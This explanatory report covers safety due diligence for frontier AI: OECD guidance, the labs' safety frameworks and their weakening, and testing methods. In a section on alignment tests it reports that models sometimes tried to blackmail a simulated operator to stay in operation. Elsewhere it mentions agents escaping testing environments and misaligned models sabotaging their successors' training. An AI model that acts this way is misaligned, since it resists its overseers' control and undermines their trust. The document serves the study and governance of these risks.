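# Safety due diligence for frontier AI: how developers, investors and regulators check before release, and where it has failed

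## What safety due diligence means and who is expected to do it

Safety due diligence is the investigation a careful developer, investor or regulator makes before releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) system, funding it or allowing it onto the market. It covers the harm the system could do and the measures against that harm. For the most capable systems, the possible harms include leaked personal data, break-ins to computer networks and help with making biological weapons. Most of the work falls to the companies that build the systems, because they have the models, the test results and the staff who understand them. Investors and regulators largely depend on what those companies show them.

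The term "due diligence" is older than AI, and people use it for three things: a company's continuing duty to find and prevent harm it may cause, an investor's inquiry before buying, and a legal defence for those who can show they investigated properly.

### One term, three meanings

The duty has the longest history. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale's *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles* traces it to Roman law, under which a person was liable for accidental harm if he had taken less care than a prudent head of a household would have. The standard was objective, so a court compared the defendant's conduct with that of the prudent householder regardless of what the defendant had intended, and he could be liable for failing to foresee what a diligent man should have foreseen. The modern law of negligence has the same origin. For companies, due diligence has become a continuing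 duty to look for harm that the business may do to other people, prevent it, and account for what was done about it.

Someone buying a company means something else by the term. The buyer's due diligence is a search through the target's contracts, debts, products and possible lawsuits, to find out what the company is worth and whether to go ahead. An investor who asks an AI developer about safety in this spirit wants to know whether an accident or a ban could cost the fund money. Danger to strangers counts only as far as it comes back as a cost, and for very large harms that makes a real difference. A company cannot lose more than it has, so a purely financial inquiry gives a catastrophe costing a hundred times the company's value about the same weight as an ordinary bankruptcy. Even the financial question is hard to answer at present. Investors have no common way to tell which AI companies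 manage their risks well, according to Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes and colleagues (2026), in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*

Due diligence is a legal defence in US law on the sale of securities. *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets people who bought a security sue the issuer's directors, among others, if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact. Defendants other than the issuer can avoid liability by proving that they made a reasonable investigation and had good grounds to believe the statement was true.

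Scholars disagree about whether a good investigation should also excuse a company that goes on to harm people. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale argue that the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights confuse due diligence as a duty with due diligence as a business process, and that diligence should limit a company's responsibility only for harm done by third parties. In their view, a company should owe a remedy for harm it does itself, however careful it was. Ruggie, who drafted the principles, and Sherman replied that the principles were not confused and rejected the proposed reading. The disagreement also applies to AI, because many of the worst harms people fear would involve a third party using a developer's model to carry out an attack.

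### The model and its path to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. The boundary moves as models improve, so lawmakers look for something easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

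A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually something dangerous, such as exploiting a software flaw or guiding a novice towards making a pathogen. Testers must try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the test was weak. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a capability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, monitoring its use or restricting who gets access. A model with a dangerous capability may still be fit to release if its safeguards work. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called residual risk. A model can also be dangerous without a malicious user if it is misaligned, meaning that its behaviour or aims conflict with what its developer intended.

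A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do if it finds one. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. A system card is a document the developer publishes with the model, describing the tests, what they found, the risks and the safeguards.

Deployment means putting a model to use. External deployment gives it to customers, while internal deployment gives it only to the developer's own staff and systems. The internal kind is easy to overlook, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point to analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems in-house for long periods, with wide permissions and out of regulators' sight. (European law adds a trap for the reader: a "deployer" under the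 AI Act is the organisation using a system, such as a hospital that has bought one, and not the company that made it available.)

A developer usually starts by training a large network to predict text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Staff test intermediate versions, and may start using the model for their own programming and research before the tests are complete. Evaluators measure the dangerous capabilities of a late version, while red teams, people whose job is to make the model misbehave, attack its safeguards. Outside testers may also get access, sometimes only briefly. Managers then compare the results with the company's framework and decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. After release, the developer watches for misuse and fixes what it can. In practice, the steps don't always follow this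 order. A bad result can send the model back for more training, and results from one version may not apply to the version customers get.

### The OECD's six steps

In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), a general account of what companies should do. All the member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU backed it, according to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (Abelson and Bijelic, 2026). The guidance covers suppliers of data, computing power and capital, companies that develop and operate AI systems, and companies that only use them. Investors therefore have a duty of their own, and the OECD suggests that they question the companies they fund and, if nothing else works, vote against directors or sell their holdings.

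The guidance has six steps, which the OECD intends companies to repeat and to carry out in parallel. To illustrate them, suppose a frontier developer is training a model that might give real help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen.

Step 1 is to embed responsible conduct in the company's policies and management. The OECD suggests setting risk levels that trigger a deeper inquiry, giving senior managers and the board responsibility, and keeping a channel open for whistleblowers. The developer in the example would write down, before seeing any results, which test score would stop the release, and name the executive who has to act on it.

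Step 2 is to identify and assess possible harms. The OECD ranks them by likelihood and severity, and divides severity into gravity, the number of people affected, and how far the damage could be repaired. An epidemic from a home-made pathogen may be unlikely, but it would be severe on all three counts. The developer could have biologists write a capability evaluation and compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. It should also check that the test measures what it is meant to, as the OECD explicitly asks.

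Under Step 3 the company stops, prevents or reduces the harm. If the model did help the novices, the company might filter biological requests, offer the unfiltered version only to laboratories whose identity it has verified, and secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft. If significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring, the OECD says the company should stop both development and deployment until it can manage the risk.

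Step 4 is to track whether the measures work. In the example, a red team would keep attacking the filter after release, count the attacks that got through and look for dangers that the first assessment missed. Step 5 is to communicate. The developer would describe the evaluation, its result and the safeguards in the system card. It would leave out details that would help an attacker, since the OECD accepts security and commercial confidentiality as reasons to withhold some information.

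Step 6, remedy, means restoring the people harmed, as far as possible, to the position they would otherwise be in. If a model working as an agent (carrying out tasks on its own) damaged another company's servers, the developer could pay for the repairs, explain what happened and withdraw the agent until the fault is fixed. Nobody can restore the victims of an epidemic, as in the pathogen example, so protecting people from irreparable harm depends entirely on the earlier steps.

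All of this is voluntary. A person can complain about a company to a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the OECD's standards in its country. These offices offer mediation and issue public statements, but they are not courts. Kierans and colleagues think voluntary standards can still gain legal force, because American courts judging negligence ask what reasonable practice would have been, and a published standard is evidence of that.

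The OECD argues that its approach closes gaps in other frameworks, particularly on stakeholder engagement (involving the people affected) and remedy. Its cross-reference tables support the claim about remedy. They have 17 entries for existing laws and standards with provisions related to preventing and reducing harm, but only seven for remedy. Those seven don't include the EU's AI Act or the main American risk framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

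OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups in the OECD's work on business conduct, credits the guidance with covering steps that many parallel standards miss. It mainly objects that the text does not set out the wide range of harms AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition, and that it overlooks governments as possible misusers. The trade unions' advisory committee (TUAC) was harsher. Its *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* called the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information". The OECD had deliberately not specified particular risks, so that the text would not become outdated.

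Some of this criticism goes too far. The guidance includes a worked scenario in which an employer uses AI surveillance to get rid of union organisers, and it warns about using AI to repress peaceful protest. For frontier developers, though, the criticism is if anything stronger than the critics made it. The guidance gives chemical, biological and nuclear dangers a single entry in a list of high-risk uses. It also lets each company decide which capabilities to test and what result should stop a release, so a developer could complete all six steps with weak tests.

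### Judging a failure

Because diligence concerns conduct, a bad outcome does not prove a lack of it. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale cite an arbitration over foreign-owned property in Sri Lanka, in which the tribunal distinguished a duty to take reasonable steps against damage from a guarantee that no damage will occur. The OECD likewise describes its standard as one of improvement and not of perfection. Four questions help to tell a failure of diligence from misfortune:

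1. Could the developer have foreseen the harm, given what people knew at the time?
2. Did a check exist that could have revealed it?
3. Did the developer skip the check, or run it and overrule the result?
4. Would heeding the check have changed the outcome?

An American case from 1932, which Kierans and colleagues use, shows how these questions apply. A tugboat without a working radio receiver lost its cargo in a storm. The court found a breach of the duty of care, even though going without a radio was common in the trade, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. Storms are foreseeable, radios were on sale, the owner had done without one, and a crew that heard the forecast could have taken shelter before the storm struck. By the same reasoning, an AI developer cannot excuse a missing test just by showing that its rivals do not run it either.

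Whether a seller can foresee harm depends on the circumstances as much as on the product. In the OECD's surveillance scenario, a software company sells its system to an employer with a reported record of unlawful union busting. The OECD considers the seller to have contributed to the harm because the intended use made harm likely, the design lacked safeguards and the customer's record was a warning. In a second version, a university obtains the same software for a productivity study, then uses it to monitor its own staff without their informed consent. The OECD does not consider the seller to have contributed in this case, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer gave it reason to expect such monitoring.

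Due diligence is difficult for frontier AI because past evidence is thin and a model's behaviour in tests does not always predict its behaviour in use, as *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) points out. But a developer can foresee a kind of harm without being able to quantify it. The paper also notes that agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google have escaped their testing environments. A company that runs such tests now can hardly call an escape unforeseeable, even if nobody knows how likely one is.

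Skipping a check and overruling its result are different faults. People skip checks out of haste, or because they would rather not know. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. Someone who overrules a result has seen it and decided to go ahead, which may be defensible because tests do give false alarms. Whether a skipped check would have prevented the harm is probably the hardest question, because it concerns something that never happened. If the check would have missed the flaw, skipping it was careless but did not cause the harm.

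A careless developer can avoid accidents for a long time through luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident for a careful developer and a 1 in 100 chance for a careless one. Over ten releases, the careful developer has a 99% chance of a clean record, compared with 90% for the careless one, so an observer learns almost nothing from a clean record of that length. An accident is better evidence, though weaker than it seems. If one developer in ten is careless and a randomly chosen developer has an accident on its next release, the chance that it is careless is only about 53%.

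Hindsight also distorts the picture, because people who know how something ended tend to overrate how predictable the ending was. After an accident, they notice the one memo that warned of it and overlook the fifty about dangers that never materialised. When a risky release turns out well, the people who objected look timid, and the next objection may be taken less seriously. The best protection is to work from records made before the outcome, including warnings that came to nothing, and to ask the same four questions about near misses. The source matters too, since a former employee's allegation, a company's own admission and an outside investigator's finding do not carry equal weight.

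## Setting the scope and the limits before testing

Before testing a model, a developer has to decide which dangers to look for and which results would make it stop. Limits written down in advance make it harder to explain away a worrying score, which is easy to do after spending months and a lot of money on training. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the basic method, in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are not in place.

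METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a published frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic issued the first one that September. Twelve companies had one by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares them and finds capability thresholds in nine.

### From a hazard to a stopping rule

Before a developer tests whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it must decide that this danger belongs on its list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for the dangers the company tracks most closely, and a home-made pathogen meets all of them. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It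 must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to repair.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lay with society as a whole. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a response from society does not relieve the company of responsibility. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which the company calls exploratory. OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. So even a deadly danger can lose its threshold because it is hard to test for.

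Few developers seem to go through the possible misuses of a model one by one, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Methods for foreseeing misuse are also immature, because what a frontier model can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software around it.

Next, the developer writes a threat model, which describes how the harm would come about. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Someone who fails at any stage fails altogether, so the developer needs to know where untrained people get stuck and whether the model would get them past that point. Experts can disagree about what the main obstacle is. A model that answers written questions well is alarming if the main obstacle is knowing why an experiment has failed, but not very alarming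 if it is manual skill.

The developer then needs a measurable sign that a model may have reached the threshold. OpenAI uses automated tests that it can run often, and chooses a warning score for each beforehand. It uses slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert red teams, to check whether the automated results reflect what the model can actually do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialists average 60 out of 100 on a test about laboratory problems, and the developer picks 60 as its warning score. A new model gets 70, so the developer runs a trial in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure. Without the model, 10% complete it, and with the model, 30% do.

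OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. It doesn't specify a number for "meaningful". Most people would probably call a rise in novices' success rate from 10% to 30% meaningful, but somebody has to decide whether it crosses the threshold. They also have to decide whether success with a harmless stand-in predicts success with the real thing.

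The choice of baseline matters because small increases can add up. If the developer compared each model only with the one before, four releases that each added five percentage points could take novices from 10% to 30% without any single release looking important. Fixing the baseline at a set date prevents this. Google DeepMind gets a similar result by comparing its models with a world that has no generative AI.

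A careful developer also leaves a margin, since users may later find ways to get more out of a model than the testers did. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, so that a model does not reach the critical level unnoticed between assessments. Nobody really knows how wide the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy referred to a sixfold buffer, meaning room to scale a model up before it became dangerous. In October 2024 the company admitted in the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026) that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence.

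The last step is to specify safeguards for the threshold. For each path to harm, OpenAI says it will identify safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and a level of effectiveness they must reach. In the example, the developer might require that skilled attackers need at least forty hours to bypass its biological filters. That would deter a casual user but do much less against a determined group, and it would offer no protection once someone had published the method.

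Even when the limits are written down before testing, no score automatically stops a release. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the safeguards. It judges from all the evidence whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the remaining risk is low enough. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, who can reject it.

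### How the three frameworks compare

The third framework in this comparison is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). All three companies revise their texts, and the table gives the version for each. (OpenAI has a separate document for its legal obligations, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, but continues to use the *Preparedness Framework* to define its own approach to the most serious risks.)

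| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, of 15 April 2025 | 3.4, of 8 July 2026 | 3.1, of 17 April 2026 |
| Hazards with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
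| Levels | High (much more of an existing danger) and Critical (a new kind of danger) | A separate threshold for each hazard | Tracked (significant harm), for some hazards, and Critical (severe harm) |
| Duties once a model crosses | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Carry out the company's own plan for that hazard. A stricter set of recommendations is for the industry as a whole | Bring the remaining risk to an "acceptable level" before release. Critical: also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |

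The companies set similar thresholds for helping novices make biological weapons. Anthropic's covers people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, OpenAI's covers anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Google DeepMind's covers "low to medium resourced actors". Their thresholds for automated AI research differ much more. OpenAI's Critical level applies if its models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months, or if it has a superhuman research agent. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, provided that automation is a plausible cause. Google DeepMind has one threshold for progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and another for AI that can do the work of any of its teams improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. A threefold acceleration would cross Anthropic's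 threshold but fall short of OpenAI's fivefold one, and whether it crossed Google DeepMind's first threshold would depend on what "substantially" means.

Anthropic had to clarify its threshold soon after issuing it. The February 2026 version described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified progress. The two can differ greatly, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double the results. In the current text's calculation, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by nine, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81.

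OpenAI has the firmest duty on paper, since it must halt development if a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind can keep developing a model that has crossed a Critical level if the model's weights are secure enough, and requires the other safeguards only before deployment. It leaves the final decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, welcomes the new lower tier of thresholds and the tighter security, but says that the governance section is thin and outside accountability is limited.

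Rules for internal deployment vary by company and by type of risk. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model externally. Its staff could therefore use a model capable of helping with a biological weapon under the company's ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, which it considers sufficient. For risks from automated research and misalignment, it also requires safeguards for "high-risk" internal uses, such as building security systems or automating AI research. OpenAI requires safeguards against a model's own possible misalignment before large-scale internal use if the model has High cyber capability, but it lists no such requirement for High biological capability.

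Anthropic wrote its threshold for misaligned AI largely with AI companies in mind. A model that staff use throughout a laboratory could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about whether they are safe. The company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and models. For the most advanced level of automated research, it recommends that developers stop even their chief executive from getting round the rules on internal use. OpenAI has since given internal use more attention, and in November 2026 its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

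### Scoring the texts

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured twelve companies' frameworks against established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. For each of the 780 scores, they gave the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

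Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a developer of language models, last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company using the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. That is three times the median, which is good evidence that much of the shortfall is not due to immature science. The gap was widest in governance, where this hypothetical company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies can copy governance from other industries, but they still have to invent much of the analysis of AI risk.

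Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for dangers not already on their lists. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Plans against losing control of an AI system often described research still to be done. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies develop their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

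The percentages need careful reading because the criteria come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, so a low score partly measures distance from their own template. The study also covers only documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The scoring gives credit for having a commitment, not for its quality. Anthropic's score is for the policy it had before its February 2026 rewrite, and Google DeepMind's is for an earlier version of its current policy. Still, the finding on tolerable risk doesn't depend on small differences in scoring, and the current policies have not fixed the problem, since none of the three biological thresholds in the table comes with a probability.

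### Limits on capability and limits on risk

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk tolerance limits how likely a harm of a given size may become. Developers prefer capability thresholds because they can test a model before anyone has tried to misuse it, whereas to estimate risk they must guess how many people would try, how skilled those people are and how often the safeguards would fail. But capability alone does not determine how strong the safeguards must be, because the same model is far more dangerous when it is available to the whole public than when only fifty vetted laboratories can use it.

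Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model makes the difference in a mass-casualty attack. It expects 100 serious attempts a year to misuse the model this way. The safeguards stop 95 of them, and each of the other five has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding because of the model. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 200, or fifty times the limit. To meet the limit, the developer must cut the share of attempts that get through from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. This gives its red team a target that the capability threshold alone could not have provided.

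The calculation is weak because each of its three estimates (attempts, leaks through the safeguards, chance of success) could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result could be off by about a factor of fifty either way. The real risk might be anywhere from roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4. A developer keen to release could choose estimates that make the risk look low.

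That is a reason to distrust a risk estimate as proof of safety, but a weak reason for not stating a tolerance. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company that states no tolerance still decides how much risk is acceptable when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't see the decision. A stated tolerance also lets outsiders see if the company later weakens its standards. Stelling and colleagues want companies to use both kinds of limit. A sign of a capability would trigger action, the safeguards would have to meet a measured standard, and a risk model would explain why meeting that standard keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance. OpenAI is about halfway there, since it has defined how large a severe harm is but not how improbable such a harm must be before it counts as "sufficiently minimized".

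### How the limits give way

The most common problem is vague wording, which a manager under pressure can use to justify a release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the 2025 text more sensibly structured than its predecessor, but complains that OpenAI never said how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework was not "much of a commitment". Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective and says that it balances safety against innovation.

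A company can also set a threshold and leave the safeguards for later. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models, and it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It slowed its training work, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation and linked to the April 2025 framework. Late that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wanted before continuing training runs. OpenAI tightened its safeguards over these weeks, but it was still working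 out what a Critical model required when it already had one.

Developers sometimes change their limits after setting them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, and that experts were split over the 2025 rewrite that removed the term. OpenAI explained that the low and medium levels had played no part in how it ran the process. In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to cover any sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Google DeepMind's rules allow it to move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Any of these changes may have been reasonable, since thresholds written years ahead are bound to need correction.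 But outsiders can tell whether a company is correcting a threshold or weakening its commitments only if it publishes each change with its reasons.

Under pressure, developers are probably most likely to break their promise to hold back while a rival goes ahead. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must then say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's rule is looser, and lets it treat the risk added by its own release as low if a similarly capable model is already public with few safeguards. Both clauses measure risk against a baseline that moves as rivals release models, which a fixed comparison date would prevent. Each company can correctly say that it adds little to the danger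 others have created, even though the total danger grows with every release.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its whole policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now describes the old policy as a promise to make its own models acceptably safe whatever other frontier developers did.

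The new policy has two lists: what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the measures on the industry list "unilaterally."

Anthropic recommends more to the industry than it promises to do itself about novel biological weapons, meaning agents that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm by using or stealing the model. It thinks this would probably take security that defeats even well-resourced groups. Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing protections to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy proposals with governments. The gap is smaller for help with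 known agents, where Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it.

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its main argument is that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then end up less safe. In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Outside experts are to review some of the reports. Anthropic will publicly grade itself against the roadmap goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

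The argument about competition has some force, because a pause by one company does not remove a danger that five others are creating. But by Anthropic's own account, the situation it describes had not yet arisen. It gave up a definite promise because of its own forecast, and it had a great deal to gain from continuing. Stelling and colleagues had warned shortly before the rewrite that companies which measure their risk against competitors' could weaken their standards together. Anthropic could have kept its promise and added a narrow exception like OpenAI's, under which OpenAI may relax its strict rule after a rival has demonstrably gone ahead. Instead, Anthropic starts from a freer position and commits to the stricter recommendations only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too.

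The timing also gives reason to suspect, though it does not show, that Anthropic changed its rules to escape a result. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had reported that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old thresholds, for automated AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Replacing the threshold may have been the honest thing to do, since a threshold that nobody can assess with confidence is a bad one. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, which covers five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The April version makes explicit that the company remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. That statement commits it to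 nothing, so outsiders cannot hold the company to it as they could to the earlier promise.

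## Testing the model and reading the results

After setting its limits, a developer has to test whether a model exceeds them. This takes several kinds of test, partly because the ones that are practical to run on every version tend to imitate real use poorly. When the results conflict, someone has to decide which to rely on.

### The main kinds of test

In an automated capability test, the model attempts a fixed set of tasks and software scores the answers. The tasks might be exam questions on virology, or programs with a flaw for the model to find and exploit. Because every version gets the same tasks, the test is good for tracking changes between versions. It is better for ruling out a danger than for establishing one. A model that fails textbook questions on virology, even when experts have done their best to get answers from it, is unlikely to guide a novice through the laboratory work,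 but one that answers them all may still be little help there. Once the newest models all score near the top, the test can no longer be used to compare them.

Red teams look for failures that nobody thought to include in a fixed test set. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave models to American and British government researchers, who found a range of previously unknown flaws and attack techniques. When a red team finds a flaw, others can usually reproduce it, so the finding is hard to dispute. A red team that finds nothing has shown much less, because the result depends on who was on the team and how long they had. The number of flaws found also doesn't measure how often a model fails, since ten flaws in a week could reflect a weak model or a very good team.

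Neither method measures how much a model helps a person. An uplift study does, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. These studies are slow and expensive, so they are often small, and small studies miss real effects. In the earlier example, the model raises novices' success rate from 10% to 30%. With 20 people in each group, that means two successes without the model and six with it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 12% of the time. With 100 people in each group, that would happen in fewer than one in a thousand studies. A developer that ran the small study could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant effect, even though the model had tripled the success rate.

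Testers of safeguards assume that the model has the dangerous ability and measure how often an attacker can still use it. They also have to count the harmless requests that the safeguards block, because a developer with annoyed customers will be tempted to loosen the filters. Testing each layer of protection separately can make the whole system look safer than it is. If two filters each miss 5% of dangerous requests, 1 in 400 of those requests gets past both when the misses are unrelated, but 1 in 20 does when both filters miss the same ones.

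In alignment tests, researchers look for harmful behaviour that no user has asked for, usually by putting the model in an invented situation where such behaviour would benefit it. OpenAI and Anthropic ran such tests on each other's models in 2025. Given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive, every model they studied would at least sometimes try to blackmail its simulated human operator to stay in operation, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*. OpenAI's o3 did so in 9% of samples and its o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic's researchers still concluded that no model they tested was "egregiously misaligned". The results show that o3 was capable of blackmail and that two models from one company can differ a good deal. The 9% does not predict how often o3 would blackmail anyone in a real office, because few offices would present the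 same opportunity and incentive.

Developers often finish with an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. This is the only one of these tests in which people use the model for their own purposes, but it mostly measures whether they like the new version. Nobody could responsibly use it to look for catastrophic harm, and it will usually miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in a million conversations has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a trial of 100,000.

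### Drawing out the full ability

Without good elicitation, a model that has a dangerous ability may still score low. Testers therefore rewrite the instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser or a place to run code, let it reason for longer, and allow it many attempts. They may also train it further on similar tasks.

Ideally, testers use a version of the model that has had no refusal training. A refusal scores zero, just as a failed attempt does, so refusals can hide what the model is able to do. Someone could later use that ability by getting around the refusals, or by stealing the weights and training the refusals away.

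The number of attempts allowed can by itself change a test's verdict. If a model breaks into a test computer on 5% of its attempts, a developer that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 5%. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This helps an attacker only if he can tell which attempt worked. A hacker usually can, because the program either gets him into the machine or doesn't. Testing fifty different protocols for making a pathogen is much slower and more dangerous. A score from single attempts therefore understates the danger more in cybersecurity than in biology.

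Evaluators can always try another prompt or tool to elicit a model's capabilities. A developer that wants a low score can therefore stop early, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell. A useful system card also describes the elicitation effort, including how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, how long the experts worked and whether refusals counted as failures.

### What a thousand clean conversations prove

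A model that fails on average once in every 2,000 conversations has about a 61% chance of getting through a 1,000-conversation test without failing. Testers who find no failures in such a test therefore cannot conclude that the model never fails.

To see how high the failure rate could be, call it *p* and assume that the conversations are independent of one another. Each goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so all 1,000 go well with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual convention is to find the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

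(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The result is a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. (A good shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests.)

For a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means about 300,000 failures a day. This is an upper bound, and the test cannot distinguish it from zero. To lower the bound to 100 failures a day, or one in a million conversations, testers would need about three million conversations without a failure. A single failure in the original thousand would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

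Whether a ceiling of 300,000 is acceptable depends on the failure. Few people would suffer much from that many tactless replies, but giving out usable instructions for a pathogen even once a day would be far too often. Ordinary sampling therefore can't provide enough assurance about the worst harms, so developers have to search deliberately for dangerous cases or show that the model lacks the ability to produce them.

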